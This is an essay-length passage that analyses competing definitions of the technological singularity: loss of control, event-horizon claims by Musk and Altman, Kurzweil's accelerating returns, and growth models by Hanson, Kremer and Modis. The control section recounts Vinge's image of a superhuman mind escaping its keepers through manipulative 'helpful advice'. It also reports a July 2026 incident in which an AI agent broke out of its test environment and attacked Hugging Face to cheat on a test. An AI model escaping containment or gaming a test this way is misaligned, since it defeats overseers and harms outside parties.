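Even if people could foresee nothing beyond a fixed date, that limit would depend on what those people knew. A farmer of a thousand years ago could not have foreseen modern life, but few people would say that a technological singularity has happened since then. And if someone happened to guess correctly what superhuman minds would do, the creation of those minds would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense. In his account, the singularity is their arrival, and failed forecasts are at most evidence that it is close.

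### Loss of control

Some encyclopedias define the singularity by loss of control, and *Technological Singularity* (Harillo Pla, 2026) presents this as the usual academic meaning, a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. But the article also describes the singularity as the situation in which intelligent machines or enhanced biological minds overtake ordinary humans. Only the second description fits the "enslaved god", one of the scenarios the article takes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In it, an all-powerful AI has overtaken humans, but they keep it confined and use it for their own benefit.

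Vinge thought such confinement would fail. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Several years of the prisoner's time, each about 32 seconds to the masters, would surely be enough to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge would not need to argue that superhuman minds would escape control if "singularity" simply meant loss of control.

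People can control things they cannot predict. In an example from Arbital, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can also switch the program off. By contrast, humans might foresee but be unable to stop the "outward explosion" that Hutter describes, in which machines turn more and more matter into computers, expanding until nobody can escape.

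The difference between foresight and control mattered in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The researchers had not anticipated this, but they could still shut the models down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group did not regard the incident as the singularity. Jackson would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. A definition based on loss of control needs some such requirement, because a simple computer worm can spread beyond its author's control without being intelligent.

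Control is also a matter of degree. Farrell notes that people do not fully understand markets, bureaucracies or democracies, and get by through moderating them and setting one against another. People never had complete control, so a singularity could not end it. If the definition requires only that they had enough control to limit the damage, a singularity could be gradual, with no obvious date.

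OpenAI's leaders want superintelligence without loss of control. In November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. If the plan worked, there would be superintelligence but no singularity under the control definition.

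A week later Altman linked control to foresight. He wanted a limit that would let people "still understand and make good predictions about the future". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as adding that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control". The word "may" is appropriate because the connection is likely, but the chess program is an exception.

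### What "event horizon" commits a speaker to

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on 23 February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman's post opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can return from inside a black hole's event horizon, so both statements suggest that it was, or soon would be, too late to turn back.

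The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* reported that Musk used "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. His 2025 statement therefore implied that people were about to lose their last chance to prevent this, not that it had happened. He went further in January 2026, when LaPresse (2026) reported him as saying that "we have entered the technological singularity" and that the singularity was "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". This conflates the event horizon with the singularity beyond it. If he still meant the same thing by "singularity", he was now claiming that AI had surpassed human intelligence.

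Fortune (2025) took the event horizon in Altman's sentence to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman himself described only people using AI to do faster AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman also reads the phrase as a metaphor for autonomous self-improvement, but doubts that AI has achieved it. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that existing systems improve particular components towards goals that people set. He compares this to the work of chemists who can make parts of a cell but cannot assemble a living one.

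Altman could still be right that people had passed the point of no return, even if no machine could yet improve itself unaided. Hutter had suggested in 2012 that market and political pressures might make a singularity unavoidable before anyone built a superintelligence. He compared this to a spaceship just outside an event horizon, which could escape in principle but is doomed if its engines are too weak. A lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence would show that Altman was wrong.

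Altman's post also forecasts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, so he did not mean a prediction horizon. In July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but in December he said that we are "on the eve" of it. His proposal with Brockman assumes that people could still choose never to build superintelligence, in which case they had not passed a point of no return in June 2025. Altman may have meant only that rapid progress had begun, but then "past the event horizon" means the same as "the takeoff has started".

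## The singularity as accelerating technological change

Some of Altman's remarks suggest that "singularity" means only that technology has started to change very fast, which is roughly what Ray Kurzweil means by it. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition does not include a machine that outthinks people, or a loss of foresight or control. Other writers who study the pace of change agree that it has risen enormously, but they dispute whether it rose smoothly and whether it will keep rising.

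### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies it to all evolution, biological and technological. An evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the best methods from one stage to create the next. As it becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, and the growth rate then grows exponentially. Any one method eventually reaches its limit, and a new one replaces it.

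His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

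Sandberg sets out the equations behind the law. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the power of its technology. Knowledge improves technology, so V is proportional to W, and technology helps people to find new knowledge, so W' is proportional to V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that go into computing, N, which grow exponentially for reasons outside the model:

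W' = kNW

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is kN, which rises exponentially. Knowledge therefore grows double exponentially but remains finite at every date. Sandberg asks why N should grow independently of knowledge. If a more knowledgeable world also built more computers, so that N was proportional to W, the equation would become W' = kW², which gives hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil considered such growth in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and tentatively ruled it out because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

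Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade. He calculates that the twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years' worth. The 20,000 figure fits a calculation that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. A more serious problem is that the estimate is hard to check, because there is no agreed unit for a year of progress.

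Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon explosive. But the knee's apparent position depends on the scale of the vertical axis, so it can't be used to date the singularity. Kurzweil instead bases his date, 2045, on his expectation that people will have merged with their machines by then.

### The merger of humans with machines

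Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the blood vessels of the brain to communicate with its neurons and extend human thinking. Biological intelligence has a roughly fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power every year. If the machine part starts with a hundredth of the brain's capacity and doubles yearly, it overtakes the brain within seven years. After 27 years it is more than a million times as powerful as the brain, and nearly all of the person's thinking is nonbiological.

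Kurzweil would still call this person human. He says that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because he thinks the species is defined by trying to go beyond its limits. So he is describing enhanced people when he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would get through a millennium of work in a year.

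Kurzweil says that growth will stay finite and will look like a rupture in history only to people who declined to enhance their minds by merging with machines. His account also includes Good's feedback loop, in which machines improve their own design in a cycle that unaided humans cannot follow. Unenhanced people would therefore lose their place in research. Whether humans as a whole would lose theirs depends on whether the merged minds count as human, which matters for any test of the displacement condition.

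In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 but defines the singularity as the merger itself, in which he now expects layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to expand the brain. This definition is narrower, because very fast technological change that left human brains alone could meet his 2005 definition but not this one. He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a shift, and he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

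The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls Kurzweil's 2024 book more a progress report than a sequel. The review quotes him as expecting "stunning rates of progress" from "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people and machines will advance together, because for at least some time machines would be developing AI without people, who would have to catch up by merging with them.

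Kurzweil's claims for the law of accelerating returns have also become more modest. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he states the law only for information technologies, which get cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. In 2001 he said that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, which would have produced about 262,000-fold growth over the same period. Double exponential growth requires the doubling time to shrink, but it had lengthened. He now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

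### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had pressed Vinge on what people could foresee, thinks that growth has come in jumps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and extremely rapid change. By this definition there have been at least two already, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He divides economic history into three eras, or growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time:

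| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson measures the economy of the first era by population. The population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. He also suggests two earlier eras, of which he is less sure, one for the growth of animal brains and one for the growth of the universe after the Big Bang.

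Each switch between eras took less time than the old economy took to double. Hanson finds little acceleration between switches. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology, including computers, visibly affected it. He attributes this to diminishing returns. The power of a personal computer at a given price doubled every couple of years, but someone who used it for word processing and spreadsheets noticed only a small improvement. The economy can therefore grow at a constant rate despite the growth in computing power that Kurzweil treats as his best evidence.

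If a third jump multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three months and three weeks. The article instead gives a month to a week. That range roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, which Sandberg cites from Hanson's earlier work, so the article's range and the 15-year figure may come from different estimates.

Hanson's dates for the next jump are looser still. By his count, the hunting economy doubled nine times, farming seven times and industry ten times by 2008, so the jump is overdue if each era contains a similar number of doublings. If he instead compares industry with the growth of brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, the jump is due around 2075. Two or three past eras are too few to choose between these answers. Hanson was also less confident than the published article suggests. It opens with the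 claim that he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, which said only that one "may" come and that it would be "just as dramatic".

The jump would have to come from something that changed the whole economy. Hanson rules out nanotechnology because it would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages, by contrast, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly everything. He thinks the most likely route is to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Companies could then copy a trained worker instead of waiting for children to grow up. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and greater demand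 for computers would make them improve faster.

None of this requires machines more intelligent than people, so Hanson's singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion. People did all the inventing in the two singularities that he says have already happened, one of which is the Industrial Revolution. Someone who accepts the displacement condition must therefore deny that the Industrial Revolution was a technological singularity, as most people would anyway.

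### Kremer's model of population and technology

The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even without thinking machines. Sandberg presents it with three assumptions about population L, technology A and total output Y.

The first is that output depends on technology and labour:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Y₀ is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of people less than doubles output.

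The second assumption is that output per person, Y/L, stays at a subsistence level, ȳ. When better technology produces more food, the population grows until output per person falls back to ȳ.

The third is that technology improves faster when there are more people and when there is more technology to build on:

A' = BLA

B is another constant. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, quotes Kremer's reasons. A larger population contains more people lucky or clever enough to have new ideas, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

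To combine the assumptions, replace Y with ȳL in the first equation and collect the powers of L:

L^α = (Y₀/ȳ)A^(1−α)

Y₀ and ȳ are constants, so α times the percentage growth rate of population must equal 1 − α times that of technology. By the third assumption, technology grows at the rate BL. Population therefore grows at the rate [B(1 − α)/α]L, and multiplying by L gives

L' = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with population in place of knowledge. The time left before the singularity is one divided by the current growth rate, so it is 1,000 years if population is growing at 0.1% a year and 50 years if it is growing at 2%.

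People produce all the knowledge in this model. If a world that followed the model counted as a technological singularity, that world would be a counterexample to the displacement condition. The model has some historical support. According to Sandberg, Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population had historically been proportional to its size.

That relationship failed after about 1970, most likely because the second assumption did not hold. Output per person rose above subsistence, and parents had fewer children while investing more in each. There is also a limit to how fast people can have children. Sandberg reports that when the physicist Sergey Kapitza added such a limit to a hyperbolic model of population, the singularity disappeared and the model's growth began to slow around 2000.

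Machine workers could restore Kremer's loop, because higher output would pay for more of them and they would produce ideas that raise output further. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely if skilled minds become cheap to copy. In that case, people would no longer produce all the knowledge.

### Two readings of the same milestones

Some of Kurzweil's charts go back much further than computing. The physicist Theodore Modis had gathered major events in the history of the universe, life and technology from more than a dozen lists, including one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and grouped them into 28 milestones. Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened, on two logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence of exponential acceleration.

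Korotayev points out that an exponential trend would be curved on such a chart. A straight line there means that the acceleration is hyperbolic, and the formula that best fits Modis's dates is

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

In other words, the wait for the next milestone is always a little less than half the time remaining until 2029. Applied to the more recent milestones, the formula gives these results:

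| Milestone | Years to the next one on Modis's list | Years to the next one by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Democracy and city states | 997 | 1,201 |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 715 |
| Printing and the scientific method | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio and electricity | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor | 45 | 38 |

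Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from different, mostly Russian sources. The best-fitting date was 2027. Korotayev was astonished that the results were so similar and that they matched the 1960 population curve that became infinite on 13 November 2026.

The apparent acceleration may partly reflect which events people choose to list. Sandberg warns that people know more about recent times and that recent events may seem more dramatic. Suppose someone lists events from about 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each wait is half the time from the event to the present, so the list gives a straight line and a singularity in that person's lifetime, whenever they lived. Modis and Panov used different books, but both looked back from about the year 2000. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's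 own calculation gave 2004 from much the same list.

Because the formula is hyperbolic, it must fail before its final date. For late 2026, it already gives about one milestone a year, each supposedly comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It is hard to say whether that is happening, because the lists have no rule for what counts as a milestone.

Modis himself thinks the acceleration is ending. He assumed that the more a milestone adds to the world's complexity, the sooner the next one follows. According to Sandberg, a logistic curve fitted Modis's results best, with the present about halfway up. Korotayev also rejects Kurzweil's forecast. He treats the dates 2027 and 2029 as signs of an inflection point, after which change slows over the long term. He thinks the slowdown began some decades earlier.

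The same data can support both views because they all come from the past, and on a logistic curve the amount added each year starts to fall only after the halfway point. Someone living at that point would look back on accelerating change and be living through the fastest change of all, as Kurzweil's theory predicts.

The percentage growth rate could in principle tell the two apart earlier. On a logistic curve, the rate has fallen by a tenth when the growing quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the midpoint. But this test requires a good measure of complexity. Modis inferred complexity from the spacing of events that people had selected, and that measure is probably too rough.

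Korotayev therefore relies on other evidence for a slowdown. His colleague Alexey Fomin calculated that the world's population grew about 2.8-fold from one of Panov's milestones to the next, while the time between milestones shrank by a similar factor. This suggests that the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people, much as in Kremer's model. Population growth left its hyperbolic path in the early 1970s, so the rate of milestones should have done the same. Korotayev also cites research finding slower growth in science, technology and the world economy in recent decades.

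The argument from population works only while people do the inventing, and human population figures would not show machines taking over research. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that change would become too fast for humans and answered that nonbiological intelligence would keep the trend going. Korotayev also wrote before the large language models that Kurzweil cited in 2024 as evidence of continued acceleration.

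### Whether new technologies can keep raising the limit

Kurzweil generally answers predictions of a ceiling by arguing that each technology has its own limit, and that people have repeatedly got past these limits by inventing new technologies. He counts five successive technologies in computing: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that something else would take over. In 2024 he still expected that once transistors reached their physical limits, new technologies would replace them.

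This reply is arithmetically sound. Suppose each technology multiplies computing speed tenfold before it levels off. If each takes the same time, the separate logistic curves add up to roughly exponential growth, and if each takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Sandberg describes work from 1975 by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found this pattern in power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting but did not think it could go on forever.

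The reply works only if each new technology arrives in time. Sandberg reviews a model of cities in which this requirement is explicit. Larger cities produce more per person, so growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity. Resources run short before then, and the city collapses unless an innovation relaxes the limit. Each innovation leaves a larger city, which needs the next one sooner. Kurzweil's five stages are good evidence that new technologies have arrived in time in the computer industry so far, but weaker evidence about technology in general. No invention has returned world population to hyperbolic growth.

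In the very long run, the speed of light also limits growth. The volume of space that a civilization can reach grows only with the cube of time, so nothing that uses up matter or energy can grow exponentially forever. Sandberg notes that it is less clear whether this limit applies to knowledge. Kurzweil accepts that the acceleration will end once intelligence is using the matter and energy around it as well as possible for computing and can only spread outwards.

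Kurzweil and Modis therefore disagree about when the slowdown comes. Modis puts the turning point at about 2000, and Kurzweil far beyond 2045. Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the singularity doesn't settle which of them is right, because it requires only a period of sufficiently fast change, and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would have one around its midpoint.

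## Attempts at one definition, and the case for dropping the term

Self-improving machines, the loss of foresight or control, and very fast change are the best-known meanings of "singularity", but writers have used the word for other things too. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature:

| Meaning | What the singularity is | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change | Kurzweil, Smart |
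| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds more intelligent than humans | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future from what they know now | Vinge |
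| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards but also instability, and ends in a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflection point | Logistic growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few, if any |

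Some of these meanings imply others. For instance, progress cannot become infinitely fast without accelerating. Others only tend to occur together, and Sandberg blames much of the confusion about the term on writers who conflate them. Even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the meanings.

The phase transition is probably the least familiar of the nine. In Turchin's version, separate systems come under shared control and form a larger one, as single cells combined into plants and animals. If people did the same, humanity could become a kind of super-organism, and Heylighen expects technology to bring this about fairly soon. People might still do research as parts of the super-organism, so this kind of singularity would not have to displace them from producing knowledge.

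### Two meanings that can come apart

Accelerating change and the emergence of superintelligence often appear together, but either could happen without the other. The Industrial Revolution, for example, sped up economic growth without producing superhuman minds. Sandberg illustrates the opposite case with a simple model based on a sketch by Yudkowsky. In the model, human intelligence stays at 10 units, while machine intelligence starts at zero and gains one unit every decade. Machines overtake people after a century, although their progress never speeds up.

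People might still experience this as an explosion, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. Sandberg models this by treating apparent intelligence as an exponential function of real intelligence. In the example, machines would seem 0.7% as intelligent as people after 50 years, 37% after 90 years and 272% after 110. Most of the apparent change happens within about two decades, and all of the apparent acceleration comes from how people perceive intelligence.

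Whether Toby Walsh predicted a singularity depends on the definition. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he predicted in 2016 that superhuman machines were 30 or 40 years away, but he thought people might have to program much of their intelligence "painfully ourselves". His prediction meets the Singularity Institute's definition of a singularity, but his own definition requires a runaway, which he doubted would happen.

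### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), as the Singularity Institute later became, Yudkowsky sorted most discussion of the singularity into three schools of thought. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
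| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, which quickly leads to superintelligence |

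Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that the prediction is far too low, because progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The explosion claim also conflicts with the event-horizon claim because it is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

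The explosion claim, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, requires each improvement to trigger more than one other on average. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to a total of ten before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred.

Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity" and credits it to Vinge. Vinge's own account fits that definition's core claim better than its strong claim, because he was willing to make some predictions about superhuman minds.

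Yudkowsky does not count other definitions as schools because they lack separate premises and conclusions. His example is the inflection point, and he asks what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition. This seems too harsh. If Modis is right that the inflection point is already here, forecasts that assume decades of further acceleration are wrong, which is an interesting conclusion.

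### Eden's formula

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the schools apart, but others have looked for what they share. In 2012, Eden, Moor and colleagues made an early attempt in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea. They proposed that acceleration and discontinuity were together necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to be about a technological singularity. A test for whether an event is a singularity would need to be stricter, because a text can be about a singularity without describing one correctly.

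In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence as a third element, alongside acceleration and discontinuity. Eden argues that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines all three, and explains in a footnote that the earlier version left out superintelligence because it was thought to be implied.

But leaving out greater-than-human intelligence changes which accounts qualify. The 2012 overview includes the work of Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who described an economy whose output doubled every 15 years, with the doubling times shrinking. They expected the change to a knowledge-based society to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Their account includes acceleration and a turning point in history but doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence, so it meets the two-part test but not the three-part one.

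Eden interprets each element broadly. The discontinuity can last a few hours or several decades. The accelerating quantity can be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy. Two accounts can therefore fit the formula but differ on what is growing and how long the change will take. Thorstad's adaptation of the 2012 version reduces this problem by requiring a singularity hypothesis to name the quantity first. In the hypothesis he criticizes, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

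Some accounts do not fit even this broad reading. The model where machines gain one unit a decade has superintelligence without acceleration. Hanson, whom Eden lists among the writers who developed the idea, expects the next jump in growth to come from copies of human brains, which need not be more intelligent than the originals. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the singularity as a radical discontinuity that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts a decade at most, and has outcomes that people cannot in practice foresee. This definition requires the transition to be short, but not to accelerate.

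### Chaisson as a test case

Eden discusses one hard case, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson compares everything from galaxies to aircraft by the energy flowing through each gram. According to Eden, he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think the coming change is more important than earlier ones. Eden therefore treats him as a critic of the singularity.

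In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) thinks a technological singularity is near but denies that it is special. He places it in a long series of turning points that includes the origins of life and language. He agrees that change is accelerating, but he measures complexity, which he says is not necessarily intelligence. He does not claim that machines are more intelligent than people, and he says his data cannot show whether they will displace people, merge with them or simply coexist.

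If that reading is right, the element missing from Chaisson's account is superintelligence, and his account is a counterexample to the formula, because he believes in a technological singularity that does not require it. Eden could fairly reply that Chaisson is talking about something else, since he says he uses "singularity" only to mean a major evolutionary milestone. But if every account that lacks an element is about something else, no account could count against the formula.

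### Machine minds and amplified humans

Eden also distinguishes two scenarios by who becomes superintelligent. In one, people create machine minds that surpass them, and writers often describe the result as a disaster. In the other, people amplify their own intelligence by merging with technology, and writers usually expect this to end disease, ageing and hunger. Eden complains that the press confuses the two, and concludes that "singularity" is ambiguous.

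If the formula is correct, though, the word is general rather than ambiguous, just as "parent" covers both mothers and fathers. Confusion starts when someone uses an argument about one scenario to support a claim about the other. For example, a warning that machine minds might not share human goals does not show that people with improved memories would be dangerous.

The feedback loop can occur in both scenarios. According to the Singularity entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that concentrates on the intelligence explosion, people with computer-augmented brains or altered genes could also start one. Some cases, such as copies of human brains, are hard to place in either scenario. Eden and colleagues discuss these copies alongside amplified humans, although the copies would be software.

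A world in which amplified scientists did all the research could still have all three elements of Eden's formula. The formula therefore does not require humans to be displaced from producing knowledge, unless amplified people no longer count as human.

### A trilemma about the concept

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument that people should abandon the concept of a technological singularity altogether. It is aimed at singularitarianism, the view that a singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The argument is a trilemma, which offers three ways to understand the concept and finds fault with each:

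- Taken literally, a singularity is a mathematical artefact, which appears in theories but probably never in nature.
- Taken as a metaphor for radical change, it may describe something possible, but the data do not show that it is coming.
- If it is neither literal nor metaphorical, it is nonsense, and so is any claim that depends on it.

#### The literal reading

Physicists may take an infinite value in an equation, such as at the centre of a black hole, as a sign that the theory is incomplete. The 2023 article argues that a literal technological singularity would likewise be a fault in the equations, and that nobody should expect to observe one.

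Few people defend the literal reading. Chalmers, for instance, accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thinks machines could still go far beyond the human level in a short time. The article calls this position "quasi-literal" and rejects it, arguing that anyone who gives up infinity has given up the literal reading and must defend the metaphorical one.

But a scenario can approach the limit without reaching it. The earlier hyperbola, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, reaches 1,000 about 18 days before the infinite date. If the equation stops working at that point and growth ends, nothing has become infinite, but the quantity has still risen a thousandfold. That rise is literal, even if the name "singularity" is a metaphor. Sandberg makes a similar point by quoting work that treats singularities in equations as idealizations, which do not exist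 in reality but indicate a coming abrupt change of regime.

The scenario still needs the equation to hold for long enough. World population stopped following its hyperbola after about 1970, and the change of regime was a slowdown. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Requiring growth only to approach the limit answers the objection that the singularity is impossible, but supporters still have to show that growth would get anywhere near the limit before something stopped it.

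#### The metaphorical reading

The article says that people who use the word as a metaphor usually rely on what Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform people's bodies, minds and societies.
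4. This transformation is therefore likely.

The objection is to the second step. As Modis argued, the same history fits both an exponential and a logistic curve, so it does not show that the acceleration will last.

However, a metaphorical singularity does not have to rest on exponential trends. Good and Chalmers do not argue by extending a curve, and Hanson expects a jump because growth has not followed one smooth trend. The article argues that the Argument from Acceleration is so popular that an equally influential alternative is hard to imagine. But an alternative does not need to be popular to be sound, and the article itself describes Good's argument.

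The article also misdescribes some of the views it opposes. It presents Bostrom's view as resting on exponential growth, but his model is hyperbolic. Thorstad points out that most models of an intelligence explosion are hyperbolic. These models may be wrong, but an argument that exponential trends will level off does not by itself refute them.

The objection is a good one against anyone who does rely on past trends, but it applies equally to anyone who uses the same data to predict a slowdown. The article tries to support the prediction of a slowdown with a natural law of logistic growth, under which any growing population eventually meets the limits of its environment. It argues that exempting technology from this law would be unjustified. Even if that is right, the law does not determine how high the limit is, and growth could transform human life long before reaching it.

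A concept can also be sound when we don't know whether the event it describes will happen. Nobody knows whether Mars ever had life, but the question is clear. Weak data are a reason to doubt that a singularity is coming soon, but not to stop using the word.

#### The charge of nonsense

The remaining option, that the concept means nothing and claims about it are therefore untestable pseudoscience, is mistaken. People can state each of Sandberg's nine meanings without using the word "singularity", and some of them lead to claims that evidence could refute. For example, Good would be wrong if machines became much better than people at designing machines and their successors still did not improve.

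The article also considers the reply that the word can have several legitimate senses, using Hanson's definition as its example. It compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he likes. The comparison is unfair if it implies that Hanson is talking nonsense, since he explains that he means an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, which economists can look for in the growth figures. The article makes a better objection when it asks why he does not simply say that. If a plain phrase means the same thing, using the word only adds the risk that readers will think of something else.

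The three options also leave out the fact that words often begin as comparisons and later gain exact meanings. "Electric current", for example, began as a comparison with flowing water. "Singularity" could do the same if its users agreed on a definition. They have not, which is a practical reason to avoid the word but does not make it nonsense. The article accepts that people might build machines with superhuman intelligence even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense, so abandoning the word would not settle whether such machines are coming or what to do about them.

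### Whether the discussion is a distraction

Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, objects to the whole subject, arguing that hype about future superintelligence distracts ethicists from the harms of existing machine learning, such as bias and discrimination. Ugar thinks superintelligent technology is not feasible in the near future and wants ethicists to concentrate on systems that people already use.

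Thorstad writes that the idea of a singularity helped shift charitable giving away from global health and development and towards preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely such catastrophes are, so Ugar's case needs the premise that superintelligence is remote. By November 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed people, so at least one company that might build superintelligence thought it close enough to plan for. The harms Ugar describes would deserve attention even if superintelligence were close. But his complaint covers "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" as well as "singularity", so changing the vocabulary would not answer it.

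### Dropping the word or keeping it

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the term is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These researchers are more likely to speak of an intelligence explosion, or of a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden transition to superintelligence. "FOOM" means roughly the same as a hard takeoff.

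The newer terms distinguish ideas that "singularity" combines. A hard takeoff, or sudden leap, does not require machines to improve themselves, because ordinary work by human researchers might produce one. An intelligence explosion can begin gradually. According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff, in which growth is continuous and eventually becomes hyperbolic. Asking him only whether he believes in the singularity would not reveal this combination of views.

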